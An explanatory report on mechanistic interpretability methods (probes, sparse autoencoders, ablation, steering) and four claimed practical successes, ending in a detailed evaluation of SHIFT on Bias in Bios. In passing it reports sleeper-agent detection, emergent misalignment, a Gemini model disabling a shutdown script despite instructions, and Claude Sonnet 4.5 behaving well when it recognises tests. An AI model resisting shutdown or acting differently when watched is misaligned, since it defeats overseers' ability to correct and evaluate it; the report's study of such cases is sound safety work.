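# Claimed practical successes of mechanistic interpretability, and how they compare with simpler methods

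## What the methods do and what has been claimed for them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Developers write the training procedure for a large language model, but training produces the model's computations, and the developers almost never know what those computations are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical test for understanding a network's decision-making, which is whether someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach another practical goal, such as finer control over it.

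That definition makes usefulness part of the field's aim, and in 2024 and 2025 several research groups claimed that looking inside a model had been useful in particular cases. The cases have quite different purposes, but the same few operations recur: reading a property off a network's internal state, breaking that state into parts, and changing it.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which computes further numbers from them. All these intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The model computes them afresh for each input, whereas its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same from one input to the next.

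Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network (papers often write "MLP"), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on. Leaving out some rescaling, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write a layer as two additions:

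x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running vector x is the residual stream, and there is one at every token position. Later papers credit this way of describing a transformer to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An early layer's output stays in the sum, where any later layer can use it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that components in non-adjacent layers can therefore be directly connected. For the same reason, a researcher can find much of what the model has computed so far in a single vector from the middle of the network.

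Researchers usually look for a direction in that vector. The dot product, w · x, measures how far x points along a direction w, and is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, with a larger value along the direction meaning more of the concept. Sharkey and colleagues think the evidence supports a weak form of it (some concepts are represented this way) and report that the strong form (all concepts are) is false for some models.

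### Reading: probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some property, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a word is part of someone's address. Training the probe does not change the model's weights. The simplest probes compute a score w · x + c, where x is the vector of activations, w is a direction and c is a constant, and predict that the property is present when the score passes a threshold.

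Finding w takes labelled examples. Many probes fit it by logistic regression, a standard statistical method. For its sleeper-agent probes, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a method that needs less computation. It sets w to the model's average activation on examples labelled "true" minus its average activation on those labelled "false". If these averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), then w = (3, 0). A new activation of (3, 2) scores 9 and one of (1, 5) scores 3, so the first looks more like the "true" examples.

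An accurate probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual remedy of following the probe with an intervention. Whether the model uses the information may not matter much for a monitoring system, since a correlate is good enough as long as it stays reliable.

Sharkey and colleagues include probes in mechanistic interpretability, among the concept-based methods, which start from a concept and look for it in the network. But researchers also often use a probe on raw activations as the simple baseline for judging more elaborate methods. A success for probing can therefore count for the field or against its newer tools, depending on the comparison.

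### Decomposing: sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only concepts that someone has labeled. Finding concepts without a list of them requires a way to divide an activation into parts. Single neurons (in the simplest sense, single entries of an activation vector) work poorly as these parts because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its vectors have entries by giving the concepts directions that are almost at right angles. This works as long as only a few of the concepts are present at a time.

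A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this packing. It receives no labels. It learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the decomposition is

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₙ(x)vₙ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the activation vector. Each vᵢ is a feature, a learned direction of length 1 that is the same for every input. The number fᵢ(x) is that feature's activation, or how much of the direction the input contains; for most features on most inputs it is zero. The vector b is a constant offset, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the other terms don't capture. The number of features, n, is much larger than the number of entries in x. Marks and colleagues, who worked on a very small language model called Pythia-70M,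 used 64 times as many features as entries. Some papers call features "latents", partly because "feature" has several other meanings in machine learning.

An invented example with three-entry vectors and five features shows the bookkeeping. Suppose that v₁ = (1, 0, 0) tends to be active on text about bridges and v₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) on text in French. The offset is b = (0, 1, 0). For a word in a French sentence about a bridge, the SAE gives f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 5, and zero for the other three features. The sum is then

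3 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) + (0, 1, 0) = (3, 4, 4)

If the true activation was x = (3.1, 3.9, 4.2), the error is (0.1, −0.1, 0.2).

With five directions in three dimensions, there are usually infinitely many ways to build the same vector. Training chooses one by minimising the squared error plus a penalty, which is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ. The penalty pushes most activations to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, and fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

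Training does not label the features, so people or another language model read the passages on which a feature is most active and propose a label. The best-known example from Templeton and colleagues is a feature that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also on pictures of it, though the SAE was trained only on text. A label is a hypothesis. To support one, Templeton and colleagues wanted evidence that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's output to match.

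The error term can be large. It held between 1 and 15% of the variance in the activations for Marks and colleagues, and up to about a third for Templeton and colleagues, whose reconstruction explained at least 65%. Variance is also a poor guide to how much the missing part matters to the model. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced an activation in GPT-4 with its reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million features. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Much of the error is predictable from the activation itself, which suggests that SAEs systematically miss some of the structure.

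An explanation based only on a model's features may therefore omit part of the cause. Marks and colleagues address this by including ε(x) in the calculation as a separate component. This accounts for the error but does not make it easier to interpret.

A probe can also take an SAE's feature activations f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on as its input, instead of x itself. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* compares these SAE probes directly with ordinary probes. The SAE computes its features from x, so an SAE probe has no information that an ordinary probe lacks, and it never receives the error. If the SAE probe does better, it must be because the features make the right rule easier to learn from the available examples.

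### Intervening: ablation and steering

Ablation means setting a component's activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and running the rest of the model as usual. In the invented example, setting the French feature to zero means subtracting 5v₂ = (0, 3, 4) from x, which leaves (3.1, 0.9, 0.2). The bridge feature, the offset and the error do not change.

To measure what a component does, pick a number m that summarises the model's output and compare it with and without the component:

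effect = m(with the component set to zero) − m(as normal)

For a grammar task, Marks and colleagues take m to be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A feature with a large effect on m helps cause the model's choice of verb. Running the model again for every feature would be slow, so they estimate the effects from gradients, the slopes of m with respect to each activation. The simplest version estimates the effects of all the features with two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. The features with the largest effects and the links between them make up a feature circuit.

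Setting a feature to its average over a task's data removes only what distinguishes one input from another and keeps whatever is common to the whole task, while setting it to zero removes both. Ablation can serve as a repair as well as a test. If ablating a feature shows that it is responsible for some unwanted behaviour, keeping it ablated will suppress that behaviour.

Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of removing one:

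x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α reverses its direction. Adding 2v₁ to the example gives (5.1, 3.9, 4.2). If the label on that feature is right, the model should then write more about bridges. The direction v may be an SAE feature, but steering does not require an SAE. Zhang and colleagues list the difference between two average activations as another common source of v.

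Steering a feature too strongly makes the model's answers incoherent. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) limit this by choosing a strength for each feature that keeps incoherent answers to 10% or less.

### Baselines and measures

A baseline is a simpler or standard method that researchers run on the same task for comparison. Without one a score can be nearly meaningless, as these invented counts for a spam filter show:

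| Invented data | Messages | Flagged as spam | Not flagged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in English | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% |
| Spam in Spanish | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Legitimate, in English | 700 | 14 | 686 | 98% |
| Legitimate, in Spanish | 250 | 6 | 244 | 97.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 940 | 97% |

The filter is right about 970 messages in 1,000, so its accuracy is 97%. A "filter" that never flags anything would score 95%.

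Recall is the share of true cases that the filter catches, here 40 of the 50 spam messages, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 40 of 60, or 67%. Either is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. Flagging every message, for example, gives perfect recall but terrible precision. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is about 73% here and stays low if either one is low. Which measure matters most depends on the task. Goodfire needed to keep personal data out of a system, so a missed case was the more serious mistake and recall mattered most.

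Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever subgroup the classifier handles worst. Here that is Spanish spam, at 20%, which the overall accuracy of 97% does not reveal. The measure is most useful when a classifier may have learned a spurious correlation, meaning a signal that predicts the label in the training data but that the classifier should not rely on. Errors are then concentrated in the groups for which the signal predicts the wrong label.

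Unlike these figures, AUROC does not depend on where someone sets the threshold for flagging. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect ranking. The 50 spam and 950 legitimate messages make 47,500 pairs, and if the spam message scores higher in 45,125 of them, the AUROC is 95%. A detector with that AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If the threshold that catches 40 of the spam messages also flags 5% of the legitimate ones, there are about 48 false alarms to 40 real catches, and the ratio gets worse as true cases become rarer.

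### The four claims

In March 2024, Marks and colleagues took a classifier that had learned to rely on gender instead of profession. They claimed that a person could remove this bias by inspecting the features behind the classifier's decisions and ablating the irrelevant ones, without any labelled data that distinguished gender from profession.

In April 2024, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid 2024) presented Anthropic's claim that a very simple probe can detect, before a sleeper agent writes anything, that it is about to misbehave. Sleeper agents are models that researchers deliberately train to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt.

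In June 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published work on emergent misalignment, the broadly malicious behaviour that can appear after a model is trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. They compared SAE features before and after that training and claimed to have found a few that control the behaviour, the most important being one for a "toxic persona".

In October 2025 Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported on a project with Rakuten, the Japanese internet group, to detect personal data in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Goodfire claimed that Rakuten had put SAE probes into production for this, and that it was the first known case of a business using SAEs as a safeguard on a language model.

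## What counts as a practical success

All four are claims of success, but researchers judge success by three different standards. The easiest to meet is that the method works as intended, for example that the classifier stops relying on gender or the detector catches the sleeper agent. A harder standard is that the method beats the alternatives given the same data, labels, model access, computing power and human time. The hardest is that no other method does the job.

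A detector might outperform every alternative and still raise too many false alarms for anyone to use it. The more common complaint about interpretability is that its methods work but don't outperform the alternatives. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, made this complaint about *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Claude 3 Sonnet work, after publishing ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do. He credited the paper with proofs of concept on a useful type of task, but not with finding and removing a harmful behaviour competitively, which was also on his list. He thought a better test would start with a fixed set of edits to the model, use the SAE to make them, and compare the results with fine-tuning and the other usual ways of changing a model's behaviour.

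In a survey of over 200 papers, Zhang and colleagues say it remains unclear whether mechanistic interpretability is indispensable for any downstream task. A downstream task is one whose goal doesn't refer to interpretability, such as making a model more honest, as opposed to finding the circuit for honesty.

Proving that a method is indispensable is also nearly impossible, because researchers can't test every alternative, especially those not yet invented. They can show at most that the known alternatives fail under stated conditions. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues from principle that mechanistic methods are most needed for jobs such as verifying that a model lacks some capability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. This seems right, but it only supports the need for some such tool, and today's tools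 may not be good enough. According to the same survey, the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested. The survey also cites an experiment in which current mechanistic tools gave no clear gains to AI agents investigating other models.

A method can be worth using without being indispensable, because it may be cheaper or faster than the others. So for most purposes, what matters is whether it beats the alternatives.

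### The argument from usefulness to understanding

Samuel Marks, first author on the feature-circuits work, thinks success on a downstream task is evidence that researchers have understood something. He calls research that aims to demonstrate such success "practical interpretability" in *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*.

He worries that interpretability findings may be illusory. Saliency maps, for example, are meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a classifier, but they looked just as convincing when researchers made them for a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. He also worries that a finding may be true but have no practical use.

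Marks illustrates the second worry with neuroscience. Some neuroscientists have long thought that their field could produce a strong truth serum, and the field has probably made relevant discoveries. Yet as far as Marks knows, no serum from neuroscience works better than alcohol, which people have had for thousands of years. Outsiders can't easily tell whether neuroscience needs only a few more discoveries to beat alcohol or many more. Interpretability is in a similar position, and a win, even on a toy task, would be some evidence that its discoveries are leading to something usable.

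Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. A true and important account of a model's internals should permit better interventions than people could make without it.
2. A fair contest with methods from outside interpretability will show whether the interventions are better.
3. An illusory or trivial account would be unlikely to win such a contest.
4. So a win supports the account.

It's easy to leave out the third step, but the conclusion depends on it. In terms of probability,

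odds after a win = odds before × P(win if the account is true) ÷ P(win if it is false)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an account has a 50% chance of being true, and that it would win 40% of the time if true and 10% of the time if false. A win then raises the probability that it is true to 80%, and a loss lowers it to 40%. But if a false account would win 30% of the time, because the method can succeed for other reasons, a win raises the probability only to about 57%. A win is therefore strong evidence for an account only if a true account is much more likely to win than a false one, and there are reasons to think that the difference is often small.

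A true account of how a model produces a behaviour does not reliably permit better interventions. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm it with causal tests, and still be unable to control the behaviour. One reason is that other parts of the network sometimes compensate when an intervention disables a component. An explanation may also be correct about one pathway and miss others that produce the same behaviour.

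Even when understanding a model's behaviour helps, a simple method may help as much. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Tracing the confusion through the model's layers could presumably have explained it exactly, but would not have led to a better fix.

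An interpretability method can lose to a simpler one and still provide understanding. Neuroscience has plenty of true theories that have not produced an intervention that works better than alcohol. Judged only by practical results, Darwin's theory would have counted for little until somebody used it to breed better crops. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) discuss a related defence of curiosity-driven research by David Bau, who argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will turn out to be useful. They accept his argument and propose that the field keep track of what its findings make possible, without requiring every project to have an immediate use.

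A comparison shows which method is better only if it is fair. Suppose someone proposes a way to make a model more honest, using its activations and a set of examples of honest answers. The alternatives to test it against include telling the model to be honest, putting some of the examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model on them. Beating another interpretability method is not enough. Orgad and colleagues call that standard "grading on a curve", and they cite the AxBench benchmark, in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

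Comparisons within the field can help people choose between interpretability tools. *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, tests how well different methods locate the parts of a model that carry out a task, or the place where the model computes a given concept. SAE features were no better than individual neurons for locating concepts, and a method that uses labels did best. But these are interpretability tasks, so the results don't yet show that the best method is useful to people outside the field.

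**Would a false account lose?** This is the weakest step, I mean the one with the clearest counterexamples.

An intervention can succeed even when researchers understand little of the mechanism behind it. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a direction representing awareness of being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. According to the DeepMind team, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, sparse autoencoders did no better, and the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Had they also offered a detailed account of the mechanism, the intervention's success would have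 been weak evidence for those details.

Marks has a similar doubt about his own work, because deleting gendered words was competitive with his method for removing gender bias. Barez and colleagues make the general point that the claim that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than the claim that someone has precisely identified the mechanism.

The argument can still hold despite these objections if success in the contest depends more closely on the explanation. Orgad and colleagues suggest checking whether the chosen component explains the behaviour better than alternatives do, and whether changing it leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. If a method uses labels to choose which features to ablate, an obvious control is to ablate the same number of features chosen another way. If the control works equally well, the labels contributed nothing to the result.

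A win is also poor evidence of how much researchers have understood. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, discusses a more direct measure. Researchers replace a component with a simplified version that does only what the explanation describes, then measure how much of the component's contribution to the model's predictions remains. The scale runs from 0%, the result of replacing the component with its average output, to 100%, the result of leaving it alone. For one part of GPT-2 Small, a small, old language model, an explanation recovered 77%, and a more specific version recovered 30–40%.

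One participant thought that an explanation of a large model would need to recover something like 99% of its performance. On rough numbers, an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5, and might leave out whatever made GPT-4 more dangerous. Another replied that explaining an important part of a model, or just the gist, could still be useful. Both can be right, because a rough explanation may be enough to remove a known bias, while ruling out a hidden danger may take a nearly complete one. Removing the bias would not show that a nearly complete explanation is achievable.

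### Whether a probe counts as mechanistic

Even when a method clearly outperforms the alternatives, people disagree about whether to credit mechanistic interpretability. Linear probes are the hard case because they can find information in a model's activations without explaining how the model computes or uses it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace confusion about the word "mechanistic" to its four uses. The narrow technical use requires a claim about causes, while the broad technical use covers any exploration of a model's internals. The two cultural uses refer to a particular movement of researchers and to the whole field of interpretability.

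Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the strictest version of the narrow use in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They require an explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper, defines these terms. The explanation must be about the network itself rather than, for example, the procedure for sampling words from it. It must also refer to real entities inside the network, trace a continuous chain of causes from start to finish, and make testable predictions. A probe's accuracy can be tested, but a probe does not trace a chain of causes.

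Barez and colleagues use a less demanding standard, under which an analysis is mechanistic if it engages with a model's internals and uses interventions to support a causal claim. A probe alone still doesn't qualify, though it can become mechanistic if researchers then intervene along the direction it found. They don't apply this standard consistently, since linear probes are the first method they list for "mechanistic monitoring".

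The broad use is common in surveys. Zhang and colleagues include probing among their methods for locating information in a model, and Sharkey and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, also count probes as part of the field. Applied to the methods in this report, the definitions give different answers:

| Method | Any study of internals | Internals plus a causal test | Complete causal chain |
|---|---|---|---|
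| Linear probe | Yes | No | No |
| Steering along a direction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ablating labelled SAE features | Yes | Yes | No |
| Feature circuit tested by ablation | Yes | Yes | In part |

The last entry is "in part" because a feature circuit traces links between features but also includes error terms that nobody can interpret.

Researchers in natural language processing were using probes to study grammar in neural networks well before mechanistic interpretability became a separate community. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), many of them criticised the newcomers for rediscovering existing methods, while the newcomers held that detailed explanations of mechanisms gave deeper insight. Researchers who remember this may object when a successful probe is credited to mechanistic interpretability.

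Whether a success counts as mechanistic interpretability matters to anyone who wants to know what it supports. A good probe is evidence that reading activations is useful, but not that researchers can explain how a model works, or that more elaborate tools that had no part in the result are useful. The DeepMind team doesn't much mind what people call its work. It says that its own pragmatic programme is not really mechanistic interpretability, and that the steering of Sonnet 4.5 wasn't either, because the main result was an application rather than an understanding.

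### What to ask about each case

The relevant questions for each case are which baselines the researchers ran, what each method was allowed to use, how realistic the task was, who made the measurements, and whether anyone has repeated them.

The baselines should include the best available method, even if the researchers didn't think of it at the time. Prompting and fine-tuning are the usual minimum. Marks expects standard machine learning to outperform interpretability on any problem that people can readily detect from a model's behaviour, so an interpretability win on such a problem is convincing only if the baselines are especially strong.

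Methods that need different resources are hard to compare fairly. An SAE needs no labels, which helps when labels are scarce or nobody knows what to look for, but it takes a lot of computing power to train. Whether to count that computation against a single task or spread it over every later use is a matter of judgement, and Casper grants that this makes comparisons difficult. The rules of a contest can also exclude the obvious solution, such as collecting more labels. A method may then win fairly but be of no interest to a company that could collect the labels quickly.

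Realism matters because many studies use small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single word. Others use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show some bad behaviour. Researchers then know the right answer, but the DeepMind team holds projects that use model organisms to a higher standard because the behaviour may have quirks that natural cases lack. A detector can also do well on a test for the wrong reason. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It would get an excellent score but miss any strategic deception.

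In all four cases, people who had developed the method or were applying it made the first measurements. This is normal in research and no reason to dismiss the results, but these people choose the task, baselines and examples, and they have an interest in the outcome. Outside review offers some protection. Casper complained in 2024 that Anthropic's interpretability research did not go through peer review.

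Repeating the same experiment can reveal mistakes or luck, while trying the method on other models and data tests whether the result was specific to the original setting. Both are worth doing for steering, because Barez and colleagues report that steering directions derived from one dataset often work less well on related tasks.

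## Removing gender from a profession classifier

A spurious correlation is hardest to deal with when it holds for every training example. Suppose every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier that relies on gender will then give the same answers on that data as one that relies on profession, so no one can tell them apart by checking their answers against the labels.

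Most remedies need disambiguating data, meaning labelled examples on which the two signals disagree, such as male nurses. Marks and colleagues wanted a method for tasks that have no such examples, as when all the X-rays of sick patients come from one hospital and all those of healthy patients from another. They also had in mind a more distant problem with training language models by rating their answers. Good behaviour and behaviour that only looks good to the rater may earn the same reward throughout training, so people can't tell from the ratings which one the model has learned.

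Their method is SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps:

1. Find the SAE features that most affect the classifier's answers on the training data.
2. Have a person look at each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the features that the person judged irrelevant.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same training data with those features still ablated.

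The person has to know what the task is, but in principle doesn't have to know which unwanted signal to look for.

### How SHIFT scores a feature

The first step measures what happens to the classifier's loss when a feature disappears. For a text x with correct label y, the loss is

m(x) = −log C(y | x)

where C(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is zero if the classifier is certain and right, and it grows as that probability falls. A feature's indirect effect, or IE, is the ablation measure described earlier: m with the feature's activation a set to zero, minus m as normal. It is positive if the classifier does worse without the feature. The name comes from the statistics of causation, where an indirect effect is the part of an input's influence on an output that passes through some intermediate variable, here the feature. For grammar tasks,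 where inputs come in matched pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", Marks and colleagues replace a with its value on the other sentence. Biographies don't come in matched pairs, so they use zero.

The cheapest way to estimate the effect, attribution patching, assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate as the activation goes from a to 0:

IE ≈ (0 − a) × (slope of m at a)

This goes wrong when the classifier is already confident, because the loss is then almost flat near a, even if removing the feature altogether would raise it a lot. A more careful estimate averages the slope over ten evenly spaced points, 0, 0.1a, 0.2a and so on up to 0.9a:

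IE ≈ (0 − a) × (average slope of m at the ten points)

In an invented example, the loss m = log(1 + e^(−a)) depends on only one feature, a, and a = 4. Setting the feature to zero raises the loss from 0.018 to 0.693, so the true effect is 0.675. Attribution patching estimates the effect as 0.07, and the ten-point average estimates it as 0.77.

Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest parts of the model, so they used the ten-point average. They added up a feature's effects over all the tokens in a biography, averaged the totals over biographies, and kept the features whose average was large enough, whether positive or negative.

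The result is a feature circuit, which also records the links between features. But the person in the second step judges features one at a time, so a ranked list of features would probably have worked as well. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) later automated SHIFT with such a list in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. So if SHIFT succeeds, it is much more because of the SAE features than because of the circuit.

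### The Bias in Bios experiment

The biographies came from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a dataset that gives each person's occupation and gender. Marks and colleagues drew two sets from it. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The challenge was to train a classifier on the ambiguous set that would do well on the balanced one, without using the balanced set's labels to build it.

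To build the classifier, the researchers ran each biography through Pythia-70M and averaged the residual stream vectors at the end of layer 4 over all the tokens. (Pythia-70M has six layers, numbered from 0, so layer 4 is the second to last.) They then fitted a logistic regression to the averages without changing the language model.

They report three scores on the balanced set. Profession accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's profession. Gender accuracy is how often the same answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. The ideal gender accuracy is 50%, because the set is balanced. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. A classifier that used only gender would score 50%, 100% and 0%, respectively.

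SHIFT's first step found 67 features. To interpret each one, the researchers looked at the passages that activated it most in a large general text corpus, and at which tokens became more or less likely when they ablated it. Many detected gendered pronouns or names. One feature in layer 3 was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so the researchers marked it for removal. They kept one that was active on "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 features irrelevant and kept the other 12.

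This depends on people being able to tell what a feature represents. Raters gave the 30 SAE features with the largest effects on this task an average of 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, and gave the corresponding neurons 36.0. The raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, so other people might find the features harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues had planned to run SHIFT on neurons as a baseline, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

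The paper compares SHIFT with several other procedures. One ablates the same number of SAE features as SHIFT, but chooses them at random. Another, concept bottleneck probing, uses no SAE. Someone picks 20 keywords they consider relevant to the task, such as "hospital", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation", and the procedure measures how similar the model's vector for a biography is to its vector for each keyword. It then trains a classifier on only those 20 similarity scores.

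The remaining procedures use labels from the balanced set, which SHIFT cannot use. The feature skyline ablates as many features as SHIFT does, choosing those in the circuit with the greatest effect on gender accuracy. The neuron skyline does the same with neurons, but sets each to its average instead of zero. The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set's profession labels.

| Accuracy on the balanced set (%) | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
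|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random ablation | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
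| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

On Pythia, the original classifier relied heavily on gender. It was right about 99% of male professors and female nurses, who fit the training pattern, and about 25% of male nurses and female professors, who don't. After the ablation these averages were roughly 93% and 85%, and after retraining 95% and 91%. Because the four groups are the same size, the averages can be calculated from the profession and gender scores, as profession + gender − 50 for the people who fit the pattern and profession − gender + 50 for those who don't.

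Retraining was the riskier step because the training data still contained only male professors and female nurses. If the ablation had left enough gender information in the activations, the classifier could have gone back to using it, but it mostly didn't. With retraining, SHIFT equalled the oracle's profession accuracy and came within three points of its worst-group accuracy, without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. I think SHIFT succeeded at what it was designed to do.

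The random ablation is less informative than it looks, because fewer than half of the features in the Pythia SAEs were active even once in a batch of 512 tokens. Ablating 55 features drawn at random from the whole collection would rarely change anything, however well or badly people had chosen theirs.

The feature skyline, which chooses features automatically, is a better comparison. On Pythia, people who used no balanced labels chose features that gave the same profession accuracy as the skyline and a worst-group accuracy 13 points higher. The skyline isn't a true upper limit because it selects features by their effect on gender accuracy, without accounting for what they contribute to recognising professions. This is a serious problem for the neuron skyline, since the neurons that matter most for gender also matter for profession.

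### The larger model

The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 adds Gemma-2-2B, a much larger open model from Google for which SAEs were already public. The circuit in this model had 46 features, and the researchers judged 43 of them irrelevant.

Here the ablation removed the classifier's dependence on gender but did a lot of damage. Profession accuracy was only 76.0% overall and 50.0% in the worst group. The errors no longer depended on gender, though. By the same arithmetic as before, accuracy was about 78% on people who fit the training pattern and 75% on those who didn't. Retraining repaired the damage, and the final scores nearly equal the oracle's.

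On Gemma, concept bottleneck probing did much better than on Pythia and beat SHIFT without retraining by a wide margin. SHIFT with retraining is the fairer comparison, since concept bottleneck probing also trains its classifier from scratch on the ambiguous set. With retraining, SHIFT led on Gemma by about 5 points on profession and 6 in the worst group, compared with 10 and 21 on Pythia.

The size of the improvement on Gemma is partly due to the set-up. Many layers did equally well on the ambiguous set, so Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to choose layer 22, where the original classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. They disclose this, and it's a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but it doesn't show how often a classifier built on Gemma would have this problem. When Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on Gemma with the same two professions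 and the same kind of skewed data, the probes relied mostly on profession. They therefore tested SHIFT by using it to remove the profession signal so that the probes would classify gender better.

Others have got similar results on Pythia. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general-purpose SAEs with ones specialised for rare concepts, and worst-group accuracy before retraining rose from 76.0% to 88.5%. After retraining it was 89.5%, close to the original 89.0%, so retraining seems to make up for much of the error from less precise features.

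### Ten features, or none

The most damaging criticism of the experiment is that the task is too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a 2025 post, reports two simple methods that achieve most or all of the benefit.

The first uses only ten of the 55 ablated features. These ten describe the model's embeddings, which are the vectors it assigns to tokens before any layer processes them. An embedding depends only on the token, so these features can represent that a word is "she" but nothing about the sentence around it. Ablating just these ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, not far below what SHIFT achieved with all 55. Karvonen and colleagues had already found similar results, with 86% for the embedding features alone and 88% for the full set.

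The second does not use SAEs. The post's author deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then trained an ordinary classifier on the ambiguous set. It scored 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group.

| Method on Pythia-70M | Classifier's layer | Profession (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, all 55 features | 4 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Only the 10 embedding features | 4 | 85.6 | 72.3 |
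| Only the 45 other features | 4 | 84 | 58.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 4 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Gendered words deleted | 4 | 86.5 | not given |
| Gendered words deleted | 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |

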